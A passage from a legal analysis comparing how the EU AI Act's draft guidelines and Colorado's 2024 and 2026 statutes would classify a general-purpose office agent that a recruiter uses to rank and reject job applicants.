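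Under the draft, authorities may look past a disclaimer to the rest of the vendor's materials. But paragraph 12 does not tell them to look at how customers use the system, and paragraph 77 suggests that they shouldn't, except perhaps as evidence of what the vendor was really selling. If a thousand recruiters used the office agent to reject applicants, this would help prove that the use was foreseeable, but it would not be enough to defeat a clear and consistent exclusion.

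Gardhouse and colleagues seem to read the Commission's paragraph more strictly than its wording requires. They say that merely asserting that high-risk uses are excluded is not enough if the provider's materials indicate that such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given the system's capabilities. In the Commission's text, a disclaimer fails if the provider's presentation effectively provides for or promotes those uses. Feasibility and foreseeability appear in the earlier sentence about providers that have not set consistent limits. The difference matters for agents because a manual for a capable office agent has to explain that the agent reads and compares documents, so it can hardly avoid indicating that the agent could rank applications. Almost no exclusion would work for such a product on the stricter reading, but a thorough one should work under the Commission's wording.

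Law firms also disagree about how far the draft goes. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) infers from over 130 pages of examples that the Commission wants to apply the high-risk regime broadly. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* expects duties to expand considerably for general-purpose systems that don't consistently exclude high-risk uses. DLA Piper (2026) argues instead that users of tools such as Copilot, ChatGPT and the legal assistant Harvey define the intended purpose in the regulatory sense, because they determine the specific use. Those users may therefore take on the provider's obligations.

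DLA Piper's argument is hard to reconcile with Article 3(12), which refers to the provider's intention, but it has some support in Article 25, which deals with customers who change a system's purpose. Article 25 expressly covers a general-purpose AI system that was not high-risk when it reached the market and becomes high-risk because someone modifies its purpose. This provision would rarely apply if nearly every general-purpose system were high-risk from the start, so legislators apparently expected that many would not be.

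Paragraph 12 could well cover nearly every assistant if vendors market them as they naturally would. Breadth is the main selling point of a chat assistant or an office agent, and few advertisements list uses the product is not meant for. The effect would extend beyond hiring, because paragraph 12 refers to high-risk uses in general and an agent that can rank applicants can also grade essays and assess a loan application. Some assistants would be less exposed than others. The European Commission treats a tool that helps candidates tailor their own CVs as outside the recruitment entry, because the candidate controls it and the employer doesn't. But a general assistant will help the candidate write the CV and also help the employer score it, and the employer's use counts for classification.

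A vendor in this position would face requirements that make little sense for a product without a defined task. For instance, the provider of a high-risk system must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and which metrics were used to measure its accuracy. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that accuracy presupposes a clear standard for a correct output, so it suits image recognition or credit scoring better than many agent tasks. The office agent's vendor could test how well the agent ranks CVs for particular jobs, but could not sensibly state one level of accuracy covering recruitment, essay grading and credit assessment. Testing each use separately would be expensive for a company that only wanted to sell help with email.

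So most vendors would presumably exclude the listed uses instead. Drafting an exclusion is much cheaper than complying, and the July 2026 amendment made it more attractive. In it, the European Parliament and Council spelled out what the original provider must do when a customer becomes the new provider of a high-risk system: hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give targeted access for testing. These duties do not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A careful exclusion can therefore keep the vendor out of the high-risk category and free it from helping the recruiter's firm comply.

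An exclusion still has some value for the applicants. If it is consistent, the vendor cannot market the agent to human resources departments, which means giving up real business, and a recruiter who reads it is warned. It also makes the firm that knows about the vacancy responsible. But the exclusion does not change the software. Paragraph 12 does not require the vendor to make the agent refuse to rank applicants, and a recruiter who never opens the terms of service will not notice any difference. Paragraph 12 should work well against vendors that advertise for a high-risk use while disclaiming it, but much less well against risks from ordinary customers using a capable product in obvious ways.

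### The Council's rule from 2022

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, had proposed a stricter rule in its negotiating position on the Act, adopted in December 2022, about a week after ChatGPT's release. Under that text, a general-purpose AI system that could be used as a high-risk system, or as a component of one, would have had to meet the high-risk requirements regardless of how its provider advertised it. The Commission would have adapted those requirements to general-purpose systems through later rules.

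The Council's text also let a provider opt out by explicitly excluding all high-risk uses in the instructions or accompanying information. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it did not count if the provider had sufficient reason to think people might misuse the system. A provider that detected or heard about misuse on the market had to take necessary and proportionate measures to prevent more of it, taking into account how widespread and serious the misuse was.

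This goes further than paragraph 12 in two ways. Under paragraph 12, the test is whether the vendor's materials contradict its exclusion, while the Council's test would have been what the vendor had reason to expect. The vendor's duty under the Council's text would also have continued after release. A vendor that excluded hiring and then learned from support requests that customers were ranking applicants would have had to act, whereas under paragraph 12 those requests would not affect its exclusion.

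The Council's version also had a weakness, because it is unclear when an exclusion would have succeeded. Any provider of a capable assistant has reason to think that some customers will ignore the terms. If that were enough to defeat an exclusion, nearly every assistant would have been high-risk, and providers would have faced the same difficulty of testing one product for all the listed uses. Otherwise, providers and authorities would have had to argue about how much expected misuse is too much.

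The final Act contains no such rule and instead has separate duties for general-purpose models. An opponent of paragraph 12 could therefore argue in court that the Commission is using non-binding guidance to bring back something that legislators considered and dropped. The Commission could reply that paragraph 12, unlike the Council's rule, starts from the provider's own description of its product, as Article 3(12) requires. That reply is fairly convincing when a vendor advertises an agent for any office task, but less so when a vendor advertises very little, because the authority would then be inferring a purpose mostly from what the system can do.

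### The foreseeability test in the 2026 ban

The 2026 ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images already covers some systems whose providers never intended that use. The European Parliament and Council require a provider to have reasonable and adequate safeguards if any of a system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions makes such images a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome without significant technical modification. The safeguards must reliably prevent the images, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and correct misuse that the provider observes or others report.

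A clause in the terms of service would not be enough. The preamble to the amendment lists usage restrictions as one of many possible measures, along with cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs and detecting abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood.

A customer who deploys a system breaks the ban only by using it for the purpose of producing the prohibited material. An architect who draws houses with a badly safeguarded image generator therefore doesn't break the ban, even though the generator's provider does. Under the high-risk rules, by contrast, a provider that thoroughly excludes high-risk uses may have no high-risk duties, while a customer who gives the system a high-risk purpose may take on all of them.

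Lawmakers could write a similar test for hiring. A vendor would have to assess whether its agent can readily rank job applicants and, if so, either comply with the high-risk requirements or make the agent decline the task. An agent could plausibly recognize when to decline, because the text of 200 application letters is strong evidence of what they are.

But the ban is a limited model for applicant ranking. The banned images are harmful whoever asks for them, and a filter can usually detect them from the output alone. Ranking applicants is lawful and often useful, and the high-risk category exists to make such systems safer without prohibiting them. A filter also could not easily distinguish a recruiter ranking candidates from a careers adviser ranking sample CVs for a class. It would inevitably make some mistakes, and a vendor worried about liability would probably block more than it needed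 to.

### Three ways to market the recruiting agent

Suppose the vendor sells the same agent with three different sets of materials, and in each case the recruiter gives it the same 200 applications. Scoring and ranking applicants clearly falls within the recruitment entry, and the minor-task exemption would not apply because the ranking determines who gets rejected. The table shows the likely result under the Act's definition alone, under paragraph 12, under the Council's abandoned text, and under a hypothetical rule that applied the 2026 ban's foreseeability test to hiring.

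| The vendor's materials | Article 3(12) alone | Paragraph 12 | Council's 2022 text | Foreseeability test, if it covered hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Any office task", with no mention of hiring | Arguable | High-risk | High-risk | Vendor needs effective safeguards |
| Terms forbid hiring, but a website video shows the agent shortlisting candidates | Probably high-risk | High-risk | High-risk, since the exclusion is not in good faith | Vendor needs effective safeguards |
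| Every document excludes all listed uses, and no example involves one | Not high-risk | Not high-risk | Depends on the misuse the vendor has reason to expect | Vendor needs effective safeguards |

Paragraph 12 makes the biggest difference for the silent vendor. Without it, the vendor can argue that it never specified hiring as a use, and an authority can argue that "any office task" includes hiring. Under paragraph 12 the authority should win, because the vendor describes the agent broadly and doesn't exclude high-risk uses, and ranking job applications is easy to foresee. From December 2027 the vendor would have to meet the high-risk requirements before selling such an agent, even if no recruiter ever bought it.

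The vendor with the shortlisting video is in a weak position even without paragraph 12. Article 3(12) already takes promotional material into account, and a video of the agent choosing candidates is good evidence that its maker intends it to do so. The main effect of paragraph 12 here is to rule out the argument that the terms of service should override the video. Subtler cases will be harder to judge, such as a template called "Sort incoming applications". The applications could be for jobs, grants or parking permits, and an authority would have to decide how a business customer would understand the name.

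If the third vendor excludes only hiring, paragraph 12 still treats its agent as intended for the other listed uses that its broad presentation covers, such as grading students or assessing personal credit. A ban on "high-risk uses under the AI Act" might cover them all, but the Commission asks for concrete limits, and few recruiters know what is in Annex III. The vendor would do better to name the excluded uses in plain language and repeat the exclusions in the manual, the contract and the sales presentations. On the Commission's wording, the agent should then fall outside the high-risk category. The recruiter's firm, which used the agent against clear instructions, might itself have become the provider of a high-risk system.

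Such an exclusion is also harder to maintain than to write, because Article 3(12) counts the provider's statements as well as its formal documents, and software companies routinely make statements in webinars, sales calls and support replies. If the recruiter complains that the rankings seem poor and an employee of the vendor replies with advice on getting better shortlists, the vendor has arguably told a customer how to use its agent for hiring.

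## Exemptions for minor tasks and the treatment of linked agents

If a national authority decides that the office agent's intended purpose includes hiring, the vendor can still avoid the high-risk category by showing that the agent does only minor work in the hiring process. Article 6(3) of the EU Act exempts a system with a listed use if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. The exemption applies only to Annex III uses, so the maker of a medical device cannot claim it.

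The exemption suits software that does one small task, such as filing CVs, but an agent does many small tasks in sequence, which together can amount to making the decision. The Commission's draft guidelines address this in three short paragraphs that are not fully consistent.

### The four grounds

A provider has to show that its system meets one of four conditions. For each condition, the table gives an example from the European Commission's draft and a similar system that would not meet the condition.

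| Ground | Example that qualifies | Similar system that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorts school applications by the grade applied for | Labels documents in a visa file "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving finished human work | Flags contradictions in a completed piece of work | Replaces a person's decision with a substantially different one |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Compares officials' completed eligibility checks with earlier ones | Infers criteria from past decisions and proposes a new assessment |
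| Preparing an assessment | Gives a benefits official the relevant legal provisions | Recommends an outcome for the applicant |

None of the qualifying systems assesses how a pending case should be decided. A system that improves finished work must not change the rights or the legal or economic position of anyone affected. The exemption for detecting patterns is slightly broader, because an official may change a completed decision after the software reports that it departs from earlier ones. The official must first review the case properly, taking into account what the original assessment considered.

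One of the draft's hiring examples shows how easily a general-purpose assistant could become high-risk. Software that writes a job description is exempt if a recruiter has already defined the tasks and required qualifications. If the software generates the qualifications itself, it is high-risk, because the qualifications affect who can get the job. A recruiter who asks a chat assistant for "an advert for an accountant" will usually get qualifications that nobody specified.

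According to the European Commission, a provider that meets one of the conditions does not have to pass a separate test of whether its system is risky. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, instead describe the exemption as requiring an assessment of the concrete risk, and note that the Act gives no general criteria for it. The Commission's approach is easier to apply, since a provider can usually tell whether its software sorts files. But it depends heavily on how the provider describes the task, and a description such as "prepares applications for review" could fit a file converter or a shortlisting tool.

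The draft partly deals with this by interpreting the conditions narrowly and in light of the requirement that a system not materially influence the outcome. (Colorado's current law also relies on material influence, but uses it to trigger duties.) Under the Act's preamble, a system meets this requirement if it has no impact on the substance of a decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. Whatever its provider calls it, a shortlisting tool plainly fails that test.

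### Human sign-off

Giving the recruiter an approval button would not take the office agent off the list or exempt it. Under paragraph 71 of the European Commission's draft, human involvement counts only as evidence that the system's own task is procedural or preparatory, or is to improve work a person has already finished.

The order of events matters because software that improves finished work or looks for patterns in past decisions acts after a person has made a judgment, while an agent with an approval button makes the judgment first. The person who then reviews it may have 200 applications to get through in a morning. The draft treats a candidate-ranking tool as high-risk even though recruiters can override it, because its scores are a primary input to their decisions. It also treats a background-check tool as high-risk, even though human review is formally part of the process, because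 the tool's output heavily influences who advances.

Human oversight is one of the requirements for high-risk systems. If it removed high-risk status, a provider could avoid the other requirements by meeting this one.

A vendor could instead have the recruiter rank the applicants first and the agent then check the ranking for inconsistencies. This looks more like improving finished work, but the agent could hardly check the ranking without evaluating the applicants, which brings in a separate rule.

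### Profiling

A system with a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people, even if it meets one of the four conditions. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which defines it as automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work, health, reliability or behaviour. The European Commission adds that such an evaluation always involves some prediction, assessment or judgment. The exemption is for systems that leave the judgment to somebody else, which explains why it excludes systems that profile people.

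Handling personal data does not by itself count as profiling. Grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, and a customs tool that scores shipments by route and container number evaluates goods rather than people. A tool that audits past hiring decisions can be exempt if the data is anonymous and the tool doesn't assess identifiable people. It loses the exemption if it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who held the interviews, so the rule protects recruiters as well as applicants.

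Agents built on language models could easily break this rule by accident. An agent asked only to summarise an application letter might add that the applicant seems ambitious but impatient. The Act's test is whether a system "performs profiling", while under paragraph 111 of the draft guidelines, providers are to determine whether they intend the system to evaluate personal aspects. The two tests give the same result for a conventional program, which does what its maker designed it to do, but they can give different results for an agent. A provider that relies on its intentions takes a risk, because only the Act is binding.

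### What the provider must record

Providers assess for themselves whether a system qualifies for the exemption. Before release, a provider must document the system's intended purpose, why that purpose falls within the list, which condition the system meets and why, and why it doesn't involve profiling. National authorities can ask for this document at any time. The provider must also register itself and the system in an EU database. Entries for policing, migration and border control go into a non-public section.

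In return, the duties for high-risk systems no longer apply to the provider or the deployer. For example, an employer must tell applicants if it uses a high-risk system to help decide about them, but this duty does not apply if the system is exempt.

The Commission also proposed dropping registration for exempt systems, but the proposal did not survive the legislative process, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Legislators instead reduced the information that providers must submit, which the European Parliament's summary presents as a way to cut compliance costs. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the shorter entries will make it hard for outsiders to track AI systems across member states.

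The objection matters because providers have an incentive to claim the exemption. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which companies use their control over how they measure risk to get a lower classification. Authorities can re-examine a system, order its provider to comply and impose penalties if the provider misclassified it to avoid the rules. But they first have to find the system, and a short database entry contains little information to help them.

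Many general-purpose agents probably won't appear in the database. Providers must register if they accept that their system has a listed use but claim the exemption. A vendor that excludes hiring and the other listed uses from its agent's purpose needs no exemption, so it has nothing to register. The database could therefore include many CV-filing tools but omit the agents that recruiters use to screen applicants.

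### Linked systems in paragraphs 75, 76 and 90

A company could try to avoid the high-risk category by splitting a hiring system into parts that each look minor. Paragraph 75 of the European Commission's draft is meant to prevent this. If several AI systems form part of a larger one, and their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual, the whole arrangement counts as a single system. Parts that would be exempt on their own then lose the exemption. The same applies to "agentic AI systems" that coordinate through linked actions, if those actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose.

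That last condition limits how paragraph 75 applies to general-purpose agents. If the office agent's vendor has thoroughly excluded hiring, the vendor has not intended a high-risk purpose, even if the agent carries out the same chain of actions for a customer.

Under paragraph 76, a procedural or preparatory function linked to a high-risk system can keep its exemption if it is genuinely separable and does not structure or feed outputs that materially influence an individual case. A tool that sends candidates directions to the office would presumably qualify, while one that extracts exam results for a ranking tool would not.

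Paragraph 90 is harder to interpret. It first repeats that a part loses the exemption if the larger system materially influences a decision. It then adds, after an "or", that a system also loses the exemption if it belongs to "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems". This second condition does not mention influence on a decision.

On a broad reading, paragraph 90 denies the exemption to every part of an interconnected agentic system, however trivial its job. On a narrow reading, it only summarises paragraph 75, so the limits in paragraphs 75 and 76 still apply. Paragraph 90 ends with a cross-reference to paragraph 72, which concerns the meaning of "natural persons", not agents. The drafters apparently meant paragraph 75, which favours the narrow reading.

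The narrow reading also fits the Act better. Article 6(3) contains only one blanket exclusion, for profiling. According to Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, the Commission may add or modify grounds for exemption if there is solid evidence that harmless systems are on the high-risk list, and it must delete a ground if necessary to maintain protection. Neither power obviously allows it to keep a ground for ordinary software but withhold it from agents, and it has even less room to do so through guidelines. The broad reading would also make high-risk status depend on the word "agentic", which the Act does not define. But it would be much easier to enforce, because an authority would not have to trace which part of an agent influenced which decision.

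The broad reading would affect only agents with a listed use, because other systems do not need the exemption. An agent that books business travel is therefore unaffected. The reading matters for agents that do only minor work in a listed area. The draft exempts a conventional tool that schedules job interviews by comparing calendars and sending reminders. On the broad reading, an agent that did the same thing through linked tools would be high-risk, although candidates would notice no difference. Its vendor would have a strong incentive to exclude all hiring uses, even though scheduling interviews is about the safest task an agent can do for a recruiter.

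### Four recruiting tools and one agent

Suppose four firms each sell the recruiter one tool: a file sorter, a web searcher, a ranker and an email sender. The European Commission's draft includes a similar example for each tool.

The file sorter is exempt if it only organises the information in CVs into a searchable database. The draft calls this a narrow procedural task but cites the ground for preparatory tasks, presumably by mistake. The ranker is high-risk. The email sender is exempt if it acknowledges applications, because an acknowledgement doesn't affect anyone's chances. The draft gives no example of software that sends rejections, but delivering a decision that a recruiter has already made would probably count as procedural too.

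The web searcher could be high-risk or exempt, depending on its task. A tool that searches social media and professional sites for people who match the recruiter's criteria and then produces a shortlist is high-risk. A tool that looks up an applicant's bar membership number in an official register and reports "confirmed" or "not confirmed" is exempt.

Suppose a single agent coordinates all four tools. It uses the file sorter to extract each applicant's experience and the web searcher to check their qualifications, passes the results to the ranker, and uses the email sender to reject everyone outside the top 20.

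| Component | Sold separately | Run by the agent, narrow reading | Run by the agent, broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| File sorter | Exempt | Part of a high-risk system, because it feeds the ranker | High-risk |
| Web searcher | High-risk if it shortlists, exempt if it only confirms credentials | Part of a high-risk system, because it feeds the ranker | High-risk |
| Ranker | High-risk | High-risk | High-risk |
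| Email sender | Exempt for acknowledgements, probably also for a recruiter's own rejections | Part of a high-risk system for rejections; acknowledgements may stay exempt | High-risk |

The file sorter's change of status makes sense. A recruiter who opens the original CV may notice if the sorter missed a page while filing it in a database. But when the sorter passes CVs to the ranker, a missed page gives the applicant a lower score and a rejection, quite possibly without any human seeing that page.

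The two readings give similar results here because the ranker makes the whole arrangement high-risk anyway. They would differ more if the recruiter dropped the ranker, read all 200 applications personally, and kept the agent for filing, checking credentials and sending acknowledgements. That agent should be exempt on the narrow reading, but it is high-risk on the broad reading.

### Who can assess the whole

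If the combination counts as one system, it must have a provider. A vendor that sells the coordinating agent with all four tools built in is the obvious provider. If the recruiter's firm bought the tools separately and connected them, the firm may become the provider. Paragraph 90 makes this less clear because its wording classifies the part itself as high-risk. Read literally, it could impose the full set of duties on the file sorter's maker because a customer it has no relationship with connected the sorter to a ranker. Paragraph 75 is more workable because it allows the duties to fall on whoever combined the parts.

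Article 25(4), as it appears in Osborne Clarke's copy, requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its parts to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers that offer tools to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless they are supplying a general-purpose model. The provider's technical documentation must also explain how the software components build on or feed into each other.

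These rules work if the provider knows what the parts are. But an agent that chooses its tools while running may use the file sorter on Monday and, if the sorter is offline on Tuesday, switch to an online CV reader that also scores candidates. Nobody has signed an agreement with the CV reader's maker. The provider had to document its case for an exemption before release, when this combination did not exist. The people responsible for the system may not know that it was exempt on Monday but now scores job applicants.

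Nobody is well placed to notice when an exemption stops applying. The file sorter's maker can't see where the sorter's output goes, and the agent's vendor can't tell which tools the agent will call for a particular customer. The recruiter's firm could find out from the agent's logs, but the Act's duty to keep logs for at least six months applies to deployers of high-risk systems. A firm using an exempt agent may therefore delete the records that would show whether the exemption still holds.

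The vendor can reduce the problem by giving the agent a fixed list of tools. Even ten tools can form 1,023 combinations, ignoring the order in which they are used, so the vendor would have to assess the riskiest combination instead of checking each one. This is feasible for an agent that only schedules interviews. A fixed list helps much less with the office agent, because the language model that coordinates the tools can read 200 application letters and rank them without calling a ranking tool.

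## Classification by the decision affected: Colorado's two laws

To decide whether the office agent is high-risk in Europe, an authority has to read the vendor's manuals, contracts and sales videos. In Colorado, it would start with a rejected applicant and work back to the software that contributed to the rejection. Both of the state's AI statutes take this approach, although under the 2026 statute the vendor's own duties again depend on its materials.

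### The 2024 Act

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defines a high-risk AI system as one that, "when deployed, makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision". A decision is consequential if it has a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether someone gets a job or something else the law lists, or on what terms. An AI output is a substantial factor if it assists in making the decision and could change the outcome. This includes any content about a person used as a basis for the decision, so a summary of an application letter could count as well as a score.

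Under this test, the office agent is high-risk when the recruiter's firm uses it to rank applicants, even if the vendor excludes hiring in all its documents. The same agent is not high-risk when another customer uses it only to book travel. The EU Act would normally put both customers' agents in the same category because they come with the same sales materials.

Some of the Act's exclusions still depend on a system's intended purpose. The Act excludes systems intended to perform a narrow procedural task and certain systems intended to detect patterns in past decisions, much as the EU's minor-task exemption does. It also excludes a long list of everyday technologies, such as calculators and spam filters, unless they make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in one. The last item on that list is technology that gives consumers information, recommendations and answers in natural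 language, if it is subject to a policy against generating discriminatory or harmful content.

That item describes most chat assistants but has almost no effect on their classification. The exclusion applies only to assistants that are not a substantial factor in a consequential decision, and those would not be high-risk anyway. At most, vendors can take it as reassurance that a chatbot does not become high-risk just by answering a resident's questions about mortgages.

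The 2024 Act therefore covered general-purpose assistants whenever a customer used them for a listed decision. The vendor could then owe that customer documentation on how it had tested the system for discrimination, but it could hardly have tested for a use it didn't know about. The legislature eased this problem by limiting the developer's duty of reasonable care to risks from "intended and contracted uses". That limit would not have helped the office agent's vendor much, since a contract for any office task arguably includes ranking applications.

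Customers had the heavier duties, including a risk management programme and an impact assessment at least once a year. A firm with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip both only if it met several conditions, including using the system for the purposes its developer had disclosed. A small firm that put a general-purpose agent to an unexpected use could therefore have had more duties than one that bought a dedicated hiring product.

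### Why the legislature replaced it

Governor Polis signed the 2024 Act with reservations and urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to Workforce Bulletin. The law firm Lathrop GPM notes that businesses objected mainly to the broad risk management and impact assessment duties. In a marked-up version of the Act, the software trade group BSA (2024) also proposed changing the test to refer to the intended purpose of making a consequential decision, which would have brought Colorado's test closer to the EU's.

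The Act was due to apply from 1 February 2026, but legislators moved the date to 30 June. In April 2026, xAI challenged it in federal court, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). President Trump had also issued an executive order challenging state AI laws. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that after xAI sued, Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce the Act over the summer while its replacement was pending. In June, a federal bill meant to override Colorado's law was stuck in committee, according to Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30* (2026).

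The new statute does not repeal the 2024 Act until 1 January 2027, so the Act is formally still law in December 2026, although the state is not enforcing it. Mills described enforcement as suspended in October, but the state has continued preparing for the January date despite xAI's suit.

### Material influence in the 2026 statute

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the term "high-risk" and instead regulates "covered ADMT" (automated decision-making technology). ADMT processes personal data and generates output, such as a ranking or recommendation, that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. It is covered if people use it to materially influence a consequential decision. This means the output must be a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring people or narrowing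 the options.

The 2024 Act required only that an output could alter the outcome. Suppose a recruiter reads an applicant's letter, decides to reject them, and then sees that the agent ranked them last. The 2024 test might well cover the ranking, because it could have changed the recruiter's mind. The 2026 test probably doesn't, because the ranking didn't affect the decision.

The personal-data condition hardly matters in hiring, since application letters are full of personal data. It matters more in housing, where software that sets the rent for a block of flats from vacancy rates and local prices can make a home unaffordable for someone without processing any data about that person.

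The statute also excludes routine scheduling, communicating decisions, advertising and search. An agent that targets job advertisements is therefore outside Colorado's law, although the EU's list includes that use. The statute also excludes tools used solely to summarise or organise information for human review. But the attorney general's proposed rules treat any opinion or characterisation as an inference, so a firm could not safely rely on this exclusion if an agent's summary included a remark that an applicant seemed impatient.

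Chat assistants again have their own exclusion, with two new conditions. An acceptable-use policy must prohibit using the generated content in a consequential decision, and the technology must not be "contracted, advertised, marketed, configured, or intended by a person" for such a decision. Elsewhere the statute refers to what the developer intended or marketed. Read literally, "a person" also includes customers, so an assistant loses the exclusion once a customer deliberately uses it for hiring, as when a recruiter sets it up to rank applicants.

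The literal reading, under which breaking the policy ends the exclusion, is more sensible, because otherwise an employer could escape its duties by violating its vendor's terms. An employer could object that this reading makes the policy condition pointless. The office agent may not fit the exclusion anyway, since ranking job applications and emailing rejections goes well beyond giving consumers information.

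### What the vendor of a general-purpose agent owes

A developer of covered ADMT must tell its customers the product's intended uses, known harmful uses and known limitations, describe the training data as far as it is known, and provide instructions for use and human review. It must also notify customers of significant updates. These duties apply only if the product was marketed, advertised, configured, contracted, sold or licensed to materially influence consequential decisions. The vendor's duties therefore depend largely on the product's intended purpose, which has little bearing on whether the recruiter's use is covered.

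The vendor owes the recruiter's firm none of these documents if its contract and marketing exclude hiring. This seems to hold even if the vendor later learns what the recruiter is doing. The statute mentions developers who learn that customers are using their product for consequential decisions, but only where that use is consistent with the "intended and contracted uses".

A vendor that sells the agent for any office task is harder to classify. It could say that it never licensed the agent specifically for consequential decisions, while the attorney general could say that a licence for every office task includes them. The EU has the same problem, but Colorado has no equivalent of the Commission's paragraph 12 to resolve it. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, would require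 developers to list the types of consequential decision their product is and is not intended for. This list would help only after someone has established that the developer owes disclosures.

The company that made the underlying language model is even further removed. A component maker is not a developer if someone else builds its component into covered ADMT without the maker's actual knowledge. In an example in the August draft, a company that builds an application on other firms' language models must obtain the model makers' documentation "to the extent possible" and pass it on if it sells the application for consequential decisions. But this duty covers only documents created under the statute, so a model maker with no duty to create them may have none to hand over.

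Similarly, a court can hold a developer liable under the state's anti-discrimination laws only to the extent that the customer used the product as the developer intended, documented, marketed, configured or contracted for. The statute generally voids contract terms that shift this liability to the other party, but it makes an exception for a developer that met its documentation duties if the customer used the product in a way the developer had not intended or marketed.

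The recruiter's firm keeps its duties regardless of what the vendor did. Besides notifying applicants beforehand, it must describe the agent's part in each rejection and explain how to correct wrong data and ask for human review. If an applicant asks for more, the firm must also supply details about the agent and the personal data it used, but only to the extent that the developer gives it the necessary information. People rejected by a general-purpose agent could therefore learn less than people rejected by a dedicated hiring tool.

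### The attorney general's rules

The statute requires the attorney general to adopt rules on explanations and applicants' rights by 1 January 2027, and allows rules on material influence. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) proposed two versions of the material influence rules. Under Standard 1, an AI output is negligible only if its effect on the outcome is trifling, trivial or incidental. Under Standard 2, it can be negligible if independent factors played a significantly larger role. An interim draft of 6 October adopted Standard 2, according to Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), submitted for the US Chamber of Commerce.

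Both versions presume that an output materially influenced a decision when it concerns the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it (or received information that it had screened), and it is consistent with the outcome. Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm, expects the presumption to apply when a recruiter checks the software's ranking and then hires one of its top candidates. The employer could rebut the presumption by showing that someone with the necessary knowledge and authority had independently reviewed substantial other information.

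Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation, because the presumption applies even when a trained reviewer reaches the same conclusion independently. The presumption does work that way, but agreement is often the only evidence an outsider can get, and the employer is much better placed to show what its recruiter read. Counsel for the privacy group EPIC, by contrast, testified on 26 October that many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility.

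The presumption fits agents awkwardly because it assumes that a human decision-maker looks at the software's output. When the office agent ranks applicants and sends the rejections itself, nobody reviews its output. Under Standard 1, one ground for rebutting the presumption was that the decision-maker had not viewed the output. That makes sense if a recruiter ignored the software, but not if the software ranked and rejected the applicants itself. The statute's own definition should still cover the agent, because the agent's ranking determined who was rejected.

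California's ADMT regulations take effect on the same day as Colorado's statute but set a higher threshold. They apply only when a business uses an output to make a significant decision without human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An employer whose recruiter does all this is outside California's rules but may still be covered in Colorado. The technology trade group CCIA (2026) complained about this difference in July, and Standard 2 narrows it by making similar facts grounds for rebuttal. Unlike Colorado, California also exempts many smaller businesses, but it gives people more rights when its rules apply. Businesses must generally offer a way to opt out of the automated decision or a human appeal, with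 an exception for some hiring tools that work as intended and don't unlawfully discriminate.

### The recruiting agent under both laws

The table applies both Colorado statutes to the office agent, using Standard 2 for the 2026 law.

| What the agent does | 2024 Act | 2026 statute |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks 200 applicants and rejects 180 with no human review | High-risk | Covered |
| Ranks the applicants for a recruiter who also reads every letter before deciding | Probably high-risk, because the ranking could alter the outcome | Presumed covered where ranking and outcome agree, but the firm may rebut this |
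| Only schedules interviews | Probably not high-risk | Not covered |
| Deletes the firm's customer records by mistake | Not high-risk | Not covered |

The 2026 statute could treat applicants for the same vacancy differently. If the agent rejects 180 people and the recruiter interviews the other 20, the agent clearly decided the outcome for the 180. For the 19 who were interviewed but not hired, the firm can argue that the interviews played a significantly larger role than the ranking, and that it therefore owes them no explanation.

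Explaining the 180 rejections may also be difficult. Under the August draft, a firm must state its principal reasons specifically, and citing its internal standards is not enough. If one of the reasons was a score, the firm must disclose the score and the personal data behind it. A language model will readily generate a plausible reason for ranking someone 143rd, but the firm cannot easily check whether it was the actual reason.

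Colorado's approach has a large advantage over the EU's for applicants, because an employer cannot avoid its duties by choosing a product whose vendor disclaims its use in hiring. Vendors also don't have to assess every possible use before release. But someone at the firm has to notice when a covered use begins. If the recruiter connects the agent to the mailbox without telling anyone, the firm can break the law with the first rejection, because it should already have notified the applicant.

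The applicants are unlikely to discover this, because the firm never sent the notice that would have told them. They also cannot sue under the statute, which only the attorney general can enforce. Until 2030, he must usually give a firm 60 days to fix a violation if he thinks the firm can fix it. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the department's first year of work under the statute, assuming it would need an additional 0.4 of a full-time employee. According to Crenshaw, the department has said that it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adjust, which would probably not include a firm that didn't know what its recruiter had done.

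Responsibility is also unclear when an employer relies on an agent that another company operates. The Colorado Department of Law acknowledges that the statute does not explicitly address this situation. It asks who should send the notices if a staffing agency runs the software and an employer relies on its output.

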